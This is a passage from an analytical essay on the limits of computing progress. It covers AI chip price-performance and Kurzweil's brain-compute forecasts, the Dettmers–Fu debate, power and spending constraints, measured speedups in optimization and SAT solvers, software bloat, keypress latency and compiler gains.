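Shorter numbers also take less computation to multiply. In long multiplication, two four-digit numbers need sixteen products of single digits, while two two-digit numbers need four. The size of multiplying circuits grows in much the same way, and shorter numbers also take up less memory. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, but the rounding does little harm to neural networks because the errors largely cancel over many operations. Developers have trained experimental models mostly in 4-bit numbers, switching to 16-bit numbers for the final stage, and matched the results of 16-bit training. The industry has gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then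 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and each makes the rounding much coarser.

The GB300 performs about six times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Epoch's series adjusts for number length, which reduces this gain to a factor of 1.5. A developer who can move a program from 16 bits to 4 therefore gets a much larger improvement than the series shows.

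Manufacturers can also put more silicon in a package. Nvidia joins two chips of nearly the maximum printable size to make one Blackwell processor, and it has designed a successor with four. Manufacturers can keep adding chips, at least for a while, but two chips cost about twice as much to make as one, so adding them makes processors faster without improving speed per dollar much.

The memory beside the processor also improves with each generation. Manufacturers stack memory chips and connect them to the processor with thousands of short wires, and they can add layers and send data faster over the wires. As with packaging, they can repeat these improvements, but doing so is expensive.

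Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the first matrix units account for roughly a factor of 6 in the 200-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300, and the extra 4-bit speed for roughly 1.5. That leaves a factor of about 22 for better transistors, more silicon and everything else. The price rose 5.5 times, so this remainder is only a fourfold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, or a doubling every four and a half years. Chip designers have kept performance per dollar growing at its old rate largely through improvements that they cannot make again.

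### What $1,000 buys, compared with a brain

Kurzweil forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy. At 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This figure is slightly high because the GB300 is faster on 4-bit numbers than the division assumes. Using its actual 16-bit speed would lower the average to around 7 × 10^13. A working GB300 costs more than $1,000, so $1,000 pays for a share of one.

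Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that four ways of estimating the computing needed to reproduce the brain's functions gave between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and that he used the higher figure to be conservative. Today $1,000 buys nearly enough computing for the low estimate and about 1/110 of what the high one requires. If performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy enough for the high estimate in about 12 years, near the end of 2037. The wait would be about 9 or 15 years at the two ends of Epoch's interval for that growth rate, and about 17 years if performance per dollar doubled only every 2.46 years, as it did for GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

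*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book of that year, keeps his earlier date of around 2023. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he used the semiconductor industry's projections in a *Forbes* article that year to put the date even earlier, at around 2020. By Epoch's figures, $1,000 bought about 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second in early 2023, nearly 300 times too little. *Halfway to the Singularity* uses Kurzweil's own data and finds a similar shortfall of two orders of magnitude in 2023.

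His forecast for this milestone therefore looks about fifteen years too early. The appendix also predicted that a brain's computing power would cost one cent by around 2037. If the price is $1,000 at that point, as Epoch's rate implies, it will be 100,000 times what he expected.

Most of the error comes from the doubling time. Doubling every year from 2005 would have given 18 doublings by 2023. If Kurzweil's curve was right in 2005, a shortfall of nearly 300 times, or about eight doublings, means that only about ten took place, one every 1.8 years. Price-performance did grow exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted, but at little more than half the speed, so the gap widens over time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that his argument for 2045 requires $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. At Epoch's rate, that would happen around 2043.

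These calculations use peak speeds from the manufacturers' specifications, which real programs never sustain. If a program reached between a fifth and a half of the peak, the wait would be two to four years longer. Epoch also counts only the price of the chip or module, not the cost of the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

### Dettmers and Fu on what remains

The hardware objection now usually concerns the AI chip rather than the transistor. Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection forcefully in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the full range of human abilities.) He is known for getting neural networks to work with numbers stored in very few bits, so he has firsthand knowledge of one of the main sources of recent gains.

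Dettmers argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, in his view, designers have added one-time improvements: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, stacked memory, circuits that move data more efficiently, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks his own research on short number formats shows that no such improvements remain, because any further change would either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory. Better ways of connecting many chips in a rack would still help, but he expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

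The underlying argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a processor also has to bring in the numbers, which takes more resources the farther they travel. Dettmers points to the layers of fast memory on a processor. They all use the same technology, but the larger layers are slower because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He says designers could easily build a chip with an enormous peak speed, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make use of it.

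The record since 2016 supports him on memory. A GB300 can read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, against about 0.73 for the P100. That is 11 times as much for 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys only twice the memory speed it did nine years earlier, but 37 times the arithmetic. A 4-bit number needs only a quarter of the reading that a 16-bit number does, and allowing for this raises the memory gain to about eightfold. That is still far less than 37, and most of it comes from shortening numbers.

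His date of 2018 fits the evidence less well. The A100, released in 2020, already had matrix units, and the GB300 gives 3.7 times as much performance per dollar, according to Epoch. Without the extra 4-bit speed, the gain is about 2.5 times in five years, or a doubling in a little under four years. Chips have kept improving, though more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

Dan Fu replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice-president of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of the chips' peak speed, and inference, which means running a finished model, often reaches less than 10 per cent. He adds that today's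 models were trained on older chips, so they are a poor guide to what clusters of more than 100,000 new ones will produce.

Better programs can recover some of this waste. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers took 26 days to make an AMD chip run one new model about 110 times faster, without changing the chip. The starting point was extremely poor, at about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip, and part of the gain came from switching to 4-bit numbers. But the result does show that buyers can get far less than a chip's peak speed.

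Dettmers and Fu disagree about why so much speed goes unused. To produce one token for one user, an H100 reads all of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and performs about two operations with each. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip could perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one, so it works at about a three-hundredth of its peak speed. Serving 300 users at once solves most of this problem, because they share each reading of the weights. But the chip must also read stored data separately for each user's conversation, which becomes a large part of the work in long conversations. Programmers can therefore recover some of the unused speed in inference, but some is lost to the memory limit that Dettmers describes.

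Memory is less of a constraint in training, because the chips process many thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. Engineers regard 35 to 50 per cent of peak as healthy for training, so a run at 20 per cent could roughly double its speed. Even going from 20 to 100 per cent would be only a fivefold gain, which is a little over two doublings, or about four years of progress at Epoch's rate, and it could be made only once. The potential gain is still a good answer to Dettmers's prediction that only one or two years of useful scaling remain, though it would be a weak answer to a claim that the growth will end by 2040.

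The two men repeated this disagreement when they discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), but both expected a wider variety of hardware. To answer Dettmers's argument, new designs would have to move data more efficiently. Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, so the chips sold in 2027 and 2028 will be a fair test of his argument. If he is right, a dollar spent on them will buy little more arithmetic than it did at the end of 2025, except where sellers cut their margins.

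### Spending, power and memory

The growth in AI developers' computing has come much more from higher spending on chips than from better performance per dollar. In Epoch's series, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. That is a 16-fold increase (four doublings), while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold (about one and a third doublings). Together they multiplied the computing sold per quarter by about 40.

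The largest machines show the same pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9. Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The power they needed doubled every year. The fastest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and used 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If these trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

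This growth belongs to S in the formula for effective compute, so a forecaster should not extend it as though it were H. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year. Not all of this goes on AI chips. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would equal current US economic output, roughly $30 trillion a year, in six or seven years. Spending growth this fast has to end soon, even if chips keep improving on schedule.

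Suppliers may slow the growth in AI computing before investors do. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, named logic chips, memory and power as the three main bottlenecks in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026). *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains why suppliers are slow to respond. If technology companies spent $2 trillion a year on AI, other firms would have to make the copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear for the data centres. Those firms earn low margins and have lost money in earlier booms. A new factory pays off for them only if demand lasts ten to thirty years, and nobody can guarantee that it will.

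A strict limit on power would greatly slow growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt rose 1.34 times a year, almost entirely because of better chips. A company with no additional electricity could therefore increase its computing by about 34 per cent a year, rather than 150 per cent. It could avoid a local shortage by spreading a training run over several sites, but this wouldn't increase the total power available.

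Electricity is cheap, however, compared with the chips that use it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, Colossus would use about $260 million of electricity a year, while its hardware costs $1.4 billion a year when spread over five years. Even if the price of power doubled, the combined bill would rise by only about a sixth, so AI companies can outbid most other customers and pay for unusual sources such as on-site generators. Ho and colleagues also argue, in a 2025 article listed in Gwern Branwen's *'AI hardware' directory*, that power is less of a bottleneck in America than most people think.

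High prices do less to increase the supply of memory in the short term, because new memory factories take years to build. An AI chip is nearly useless without its stacks of fast memory, so companies bid against one another for a fixed supply, which mainly raises its price. Each chip then costs more, and computing per dollar falls even though the engineering has not changed.

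## Optimization solvers and other classical algorithms

Better programs increase effective compute even when chips and budgets stay the same. The gain is hard to measure for most software, because a new version usually does different things from the old one. It is easier to measure for programs that solve some mathematical problems, because the correct answers never change. Anyone with a working copy of an old program can time it against a new one on the same computer.

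The best-known measurement of this kind comes from linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when resources are limited. Kurzweil cited it in his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves as evidence that software, like hardware, improves.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Suppose a workshop earns $500 on each table and $400 on each cabinet. A table takes six hours of carpentry and one of varnishing, while a cabinet takes four hours of carpentry and two of varnishing. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and 6 of varnishing a week. If it makes x tables and y cabinets, its problem is to

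**maximize 500x + 400y, where 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6**

with neither x nor y below zero. This is a linear program, because the profit and both limits are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. On a graph, the plans within the limits fill a four-sided region, and one of its corners always gives the highest profit. The corners here are making nothing, four tables ($2,000), three cabinets ($1,200), and three tables with one and a half cabinets ($2,100). The simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner for as long as the profit rises. According to the Computing Community Consortium, George Dantzig developed it in the late 1940s, after wartime work on the US air force's logistics.

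Fractional answers are acceptable in some problems. Bixby (2003), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, found that the cheapest diet meeting three nutritional requirements from six foods was 14.24 servings of oatmeal and 2.71 of milk. Cabinets, however, must be sold whole. A problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program, and rounding a fractional answer does not solve it. Three tables and two cabinets would need 26 hours of carpentry, more than are available, and three tables and one cabinet would earn $1,900, less than four tables would.

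Solvers, the programs that find these plans, handle whole numbers by branching. Since 1.5 cabinets is impossible, the solver tries two new linear programs, one with at most one cabinet and one with at least two. Requiring at least two gives two tables and two cabinets, for $1,800. Allowing at most one gives 3⅓ tables and one cabinet, for $2,067. Because this plan includes a fraction of a table, the solver branches again, with at most three tables or at least four. It finds the best plan, four tables, after solving five linear programs in all. In a large problem, the number of branches can double with every decision.

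A better solver can avoid the branching. Adding one-eighth of the carpentry limit to one-quarter of the varnishing limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can be at most 4. This limit, called a cut, rules out the plan with half a cabinet without ruling out any whole-number plan. With the cut, the first linear program gives four tables, and the solver does one-fifth of the work on the same computer.

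### Grötschel's planning model

*Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), includes an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. In 1988, a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of the day. In 2003 it took about one minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. At those rates, processor speed doubled every eighteen months and algorithm efficiency doubled in slightly less than a year.

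The 82-year running time was calculated from these factors, not measured. The 1988 algorithm would have needed 43,000 minutes, or about a month, on the 2003 machine, and 1,000 times as long on the slower processor.

PCAST offered Grötschel's model as "just one example" of its claim that algorithms had improved much more than processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, object that one example from linear programming cannot establish this for algorithms in general. The example isn't typical of linear programming either. Robert Bixby, who created the CPLEX solver, timed a large number of models and concluded, in work covering 1987 to 2001, that machines and algorithms had each become about a thousand times faster (quoted in Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*). The speedup from algorithms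 on Grötschel's model was about forty times larger.

Solver speed improved most on large models. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average over 677 linear models, but more than 20 times faster on those with over 500,000 constraints. A model that would once have taken 82 years to solve is therefore likely to show an unusually large speedup.

Grötschel also gave a speedup factor of 30,000 for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 models and found an average speedup factor of only 68. Much of the gap may come from how unfinished runs are counted. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, by which time the old version had solved 15 per cent of the models and the new one 67 per cent. Researchers usually count a stopped run as finishing at the time limit, which makes the old version look much faster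 than it is.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a 21-year series of solver timings and notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. It adds that no related field had shown more measured progress over the period. Solvers are therefore the most favourable example of how quickly software improves.

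### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. They ran both generations on the same modern eight-core computer and, for each problem, took the fastest result from each generation's leading solvers. Among problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. To measure the hardware separately, they ran unchanged solvers on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times faster.

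| Test | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's linear model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 |
| Bixby's linear models | 1987–2001 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Lodi's mixed-integer models | 1991–2007 | 68 | same machine |
| Koch and colleagues, linear | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

Over the twenty years, the efficiency of linear solvers doubled about every six years and that of mixed-integer solvers every three and a half. Some of this gain depended on hardware, because the new programs could use all eight cores while most of the old ones could use only one.

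The hardware gain is small because clock speeds stalled in the middle of the period. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs either, so they had not benefited from the chips that made AI training so much cheaper. Solvers work on tables of numbers that are almost entirely zeros, which GPUs handle poorly.

Linear programming solvers improved slowly because they were already good. Given enough time and memory, the programs of 2001 could solve nearly every linear problem that the new ones can. Programmers have since found better ways to skip the zeros in a problem's matrix and to simplify the problem before solving it, but there has been little new theory.

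Mixed-integer solvers had more room to improve, because a good cut can remove thousands of branches. One problem took the old software and computer 32 hours and 28,354 branching steps. The new software and computer solved it without branching in under three seconds, about 44,000 times faster. The faster computer accounts for a factor of about 20. On another problem, the total speedup was 33-fold, hardly more than the hardware alone would give.

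The averages also leave out the problems that the old programs could not solve. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could finish within a day on the modern computer, while the new solvers typically needed less than two minutes. Nobody knows how long the old programs would have taken, so the speed-up on these problems is unknown. Counting each failure as one hour gives an average speed-up of 37 times over the whole collection, and counting each as 24 hours gives 335 times. Koch and colleagues show that other common scoring rules can give a figure above 8,000, which is why they left the unsolved problems out of their average.

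A faster computer would have helped the old programs little. Only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day, so a machine twelve times faster would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit. On hard mixed-integer problems, a new algorithm can achieve what no realistic amount of extra hardware would. This is a weakness in the formula for effective compute, which treats better algorithms and more hardware as interchangeable.

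Koch and colleagues expect returns to diminish because each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. Developers have tuned the new solvers on these same benchmark collections, which may exaggerate the gains. Even so, at least five problems from the 2003 collection remained unsolved.

### Sherry and Thompson's 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson wanted to know how typical the solvers were. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each made up of different ways to solve the same problem exactly. Then they compared how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n.

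Sorting shows why the length of a list matters when comparing algorithms. A simple method like bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring items, and takes roughly n² steps to sort a list of n items. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half, then merges the pieces in order. The list can be halved about log₂ n times, and each round of merging takes about n steps, so the total is roughly n log₂ n.

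| Items in the list | n² | n log₂ n | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |

At a billion steps per second, the short list takes a thousandth of a second even with the slow method. The long list takes 17 minutes with the slow method and a fiftieth of a second with the fast one. If the fast method were an algorithm family's only improvement in forty years, the same discovery would give an average rate of progress of 12 per cent a year for the short list and 31 per cent for the long one.

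Sherry and Thompson's results depend on problem size in the same way. For problems with a thousand items, 18 per cent of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware since their first algorithm. The share was 30 per cent at a million items and 43 per cent at a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 per cent a year at these sizes, and would beat hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items.

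Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with ones whose running time grew much more slowly. In 1971, for example, two discoveries cut the time needed to build the best search tree from exponential to n log n, and nobody has since found an exact method with a lower growth rate.

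Such progress is much less steady than Moore's Law. The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so its history consists of one or two large jumps separated by decades without improvement. The jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, but that share fell in later decades.

One reason is that 64 per cent of these problems already have an algorithm with the lowest possible growth rate, according to a follow-up study cited in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Sorting by comparison is one of them, since mathematicians have proved that no method can beat n log n in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Programmers can still improve the constant, run the work in parallel or accept approximate answers. Memory is the resource that worries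 Dettmers, and Rome and colleagues found that in nearly 80 per cent of families, the growth in memory use had not improved since the first algorithm.

Worst-case growth is an imperfect guide to practice. Some methods for multiplying matrices have excellent growth rates but such large constants that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants in 65 per cent of their algorithm families and found that such cases are rare. More seriously, the measure can miss real progress. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) explains that the ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed to avoid exponential time but has never worked well on computers. New versions of the simplex algorithm, which replaced it, lack the guarantee but work far better in practice. Similarly, mixed-integer programming still takes exponential time in the worst case, so its fiftyfold gain since 2001 would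 not count as an improvement in growth rate.

### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared hardware with software more directly by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether some combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. With only 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a solver needs a good way to rule most of them out.

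Fichte and colleagues chose 200 problems from competitions and gave each solver 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems at least one of three solvers could solve.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

By this count, two decades of better software helped exactly as much as two decades of better hardware. The average per solver was slightly higher for software, at 94 problems to 80.

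The tie depends on where the comparison starts. All three old solvers already used conflict learning, an idea from the late 1990s. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and records a rule against repeating that combination. Two solvers without conflict learning, from 1998 and 2000, solved only 9 and 19 problems on the 2019 computer. If Fichte and colleagues had used those two as the old team, the comparison would have clearly favored software over hardware.

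Hardware and software are also hard to separate completely. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers tuned it for modern machines.

### Whether algorithms depend on hardware

Katja Grace, a researcher who later led AI Impacts, made a broader comparison in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), covering SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. The data were often noisy, but she estimated that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware had. A later survey in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years, although some fields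 had stagnated.

*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates because researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need computing power to try them out. If so, algorithms that run one step at a time should have improved more slowly once the processors that run them stopped getting much faster.

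Linear solvers fit this prediction. Better algorithms made them about 1,000 times faster in Bixby's period and 9 times faster in the next twenty years, while the speedup from hardware fell from about 1,000 times to 20 times. But the solvers had also matured, which would explain the slowdown equally well. If researchers need faster computers to find better algorithms, the end of hardware progress would also slow progress in algorithms.

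### The software objection after these results

Algorithms have improved as well as hardware. They contributed more than hardware to progress in mixed-integer programming after 2001, and about as much to progress in SAT solving. Besides making solvers faster, they made it practical to solve problems that no earlier program could solve.

The objection is stronger if it claims only that nobody can count on every kind of algorithm to improve exponentially. About half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied barely improved, and for most of the problems, the running time of the best algorithm already grows as slowly as possible with problem size. A forecaster therefore needs measurements from the relevant field. For AI, that means training efficiency, which researchers have measured separately.

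These results have little bearing on Lanier's main objection, although there is a little evidence against his complaint that programs are brittle. Koch and colleagues shuffled the order of the constraints and unknowns in each problem, which doesn't change the answer but can greatly change how much work a solver does. When limited to one core, the new solvers varied about half as much as the old ones.

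But every problem in these studies had an exact definition of a correct answer, and usually a slow method that would eventually find it. The developers of a planning solver in 1988 knew what their program had to do, and later developers found ways to do it with less computation. Lanier was asking about a program that nobody knew how to write, even for a computer with unlimited power.

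## Everyday software and programmers' output

An ordinary program can't be judged against a single correct answer, as a solution to a planning problem can. People want a word processor to be fast, reliable and full of useful functions, and improving one of these often makes another worse. Critics who think software has stagnated draw most of their evidence from everyday software and programmers' output. They say that ordinary programs waste the speed of new hardware, and that programmers produce useful software only slightly faster than they used to.

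### Bloat

Lanier called the waste "a reverse Moore's Law". Around 1990 he had a program that indexed the files on his laptop in about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was much faster in every respect, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

Part of his explanation was that the work had grown. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the number of steps, and hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read the disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer reads it 10 times as fast, reading all of it takes 10 times as long, however fast the processor is. But the index then covers 100 times as much material, so the example is weak evidence that the program had become worse.

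Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal language, recalled in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that a text editor once needed as little as 8,000 bytes of memory. Twenty-five years later, editors needed about 100 times as much, although they still just inserted, deleted and moved text. Intel's processors had become 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought the software of 1995 would have been unusable without such gains. He quoted a saying, now usually called Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He meant it partly as a joke, and admitted that nobody could prove or refute such a general claim.

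Wirth blamed bloated software on the way companies sell it. He argued that they add almost any feature customers ask for and ship them all to everyone, so each customer pays for many they never use. The first product on the market also usually beats a better one that arrives later, so programmers have no time to simplify. Lanier made a similar point and added that rapid hardware progress causes the rush, because companies hurry out new versions to use each new processor.

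Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989 to show that bloat was avoidable. It managed files, windows and a network, and its core, including a text editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. Lanier had asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. Oberon suggests that much of the bulk comes from human error, although Wirth and Gutknecht kept Oberon small partly by leaving pictures and icons out of the basic system.

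Wirth had shown with Oberon that lean software was possible, but he hadn't given companies a reason to pay for it, and few followed his example. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)*, which the site ds9a.nl published after Wirth's death, complains of simple products that bring in 1,600 other pieces of software and 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs. A package of that size is about 1,750 times as large as Oberon's core.

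### The delay between a key and the screen

Lanier also complained that computers took longer to respond to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil told him to try using an old computer, and denied that old software was better, either qualitatively or quantitatively. He argued that faster processors would soon eliminate the delays if users stopped asking for new functions.

The programmer Dan Luu (2017) tested old computers by filming them with a high-speed camera and measuring the time from when a key began to move until the character appeared on the screen. The table gives some of his results. The figure for the iMac under OS 9 comes from a selection that the research group Ink & Switch published.

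| Computer | Year | Processor clock | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 |
| NeXT Cube | 1988 | 25 MHz | 150 |
| iMac G4, OS 9 | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 |
| iMac G4, OS X | 2002 | 800 MHz | 120 |
| Custom desktop, 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 50 |
| PowerSpec G405, Windows | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 |

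The 2017 desktop had a clock 4,200 times faster than the Apple IIe's but took nearly seven times as long to show a letter. So Lanier was right about the keypress, and Kurzweil was wrong to say that old software was no better by any measure. The two iMac tests used the same hardware, so the extra 50 milliseconds came from changing the operating system.

Some of the delay comes from hardware. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu found that keyboards alone took between 15 and 60 milliseconds to send a signal to the computer. The median keyboard took about as long as the Apple IIe needed to register a keypress and display the character on screen. Many keyboards check for keypresses too rarely because this saves the manufacturer a little money. Some makers have since released faster keyboards.

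The results also give Kurzweil some support. An Apple IIe runs one simple program that writes the letter straight to the screen's memory. A modern computer passes the keypress through several programs, each of which may have to wait its turn, but this arrangement lets it run many applications at once. The slowest machine in the table is an advanced workstation from 1986, built for programmers who wanted elaborate software, and that software already caused delays.

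But few users made the choice Kurzweil describes. Nobody sells a computer with the functions of 2017 and the response time of 1983, and a buyer can't easily give up a few features to get a faster response to typing. The delay is also long enough to matter. Ink & Switch knew of no study of the shortest delay that people notice when typing, but suggested 70 milliseconds as a guide, since people notice delays of about that length when they tap a touchscreen.

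Luu's test measures how long one small action takes, not how much work a computer can do in a second. The 2017 desktop could do far more work per second than the Apple IIe. AI forecasts depend mostly on that capacity, so slow responses to typing are much better evidence about the software industry's priorities than about the computing power available to AI developers.

### Proebsting's Law

A compiler is a program that translates code written in languages such as C into instructions for the processor. Compilers also optimize the code, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed that advances in compiler optimization double the speed of programs only once every 18 years.

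Proebsting's test was to run a program with the compiler's optimizations switched on, then off, and credit the whole difference in speed to compiler research. He guessed that the difference was about fourfold, or two doublings, and that the research had gone on for about 36 years.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, measured how much compiler optimization sped up a standard set of programs. Programs that work mostly with whole numbers ran 3.3 times faster on average. Scientific programs, which do more arithmetic with fractional numbers, ran 8.1 times faster on average, with individual programs ranging from 3.5 to 17.3. Counting from 1955, when the research began, speed doubled about every 26 years for the whole-number programs and every 15 for the scientific ones. Scott put the gain from hardware at 60 per cent a year, which doubles speed in about a year and a half.

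The test slightly understates compiler progress, because even with optimizations switched off, Scott's compiler used some techniques that the earliest ones lacked. The test also measures only part of software progress. A compiler makes the programmer's method run more efficiently, but it won't usually replace a slow sorting method with a fast one, and changes of method produced most of the large gains in solvers.

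A later post, also called *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), quotes Proebsting's conclusion that language researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. Bill Pugh, another researcher, replied that optimization and productivity are connected, because good optimization lets programmers use convenient languages that would otherwise be too slow. Measuring only speed misses this benefit, because programmers have already traded the speed for convenience.

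### One matrix multiplication, nine ways

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) illustrate how much speed programmers can give up for convenience. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, they multiplied two large matrices with a simple program in Python, a popular and convenient language, then with a series of faster programs on the same computer. The last program was about 60,000 times faster than the original Python one.

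Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, describes the version that MIT students learn, in which each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The answer has about 17 million entries, and each takes 4,096 multiplications, for a total of 69 billion. The running times below come from lecture slides by FastCode (2024). They differ a little from those in the 2020 paper and give a total speedup of about 54,000 times.

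| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| C, loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimizations on | 55 | 3.3 |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

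Python takes nearly six hours. Its interpreter interprets each line again every time the line runs, and checks the type of each number before multiplying. Python also uses 24 bytes to store a whole number instead of 4, according to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Java avoids most of the repeated work because it translates the most frequently run parts of a program into machine instructions while the program runs, according to Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

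The better loop order does the same arithmetic with fewer fetches from memory. The computer stores each matrix row by row and fetches several neighbouring numbers at a time. A program that works along a row uses all of them, while one that works down a column uses only one from each fetch. Dividing the matrices into blocks reduces fetching further, because a small block can stay in the processor's fast memory until the program has finished with it.

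The optimizing compiler contributes a factor of 3.3, the same as the average Scott found. Sharing the work among the processor's cores gives another factor of 18. Vector instructions multiply several pairs of numbers at once, and an expert can find more places to use them than the compiler can.

Using the cores and vector instructions together makes the program about 60 times faster. Chipmakers built these features with the extra transistors that Moore's Law supplied, but the simple Python program used hardly any of them. It would run no faster on a computer with twice as many cores. The remaining factor of about 900 comes from a better language, better use of memory and an optimizing compiler, and much of that speedup was available on older machines too.

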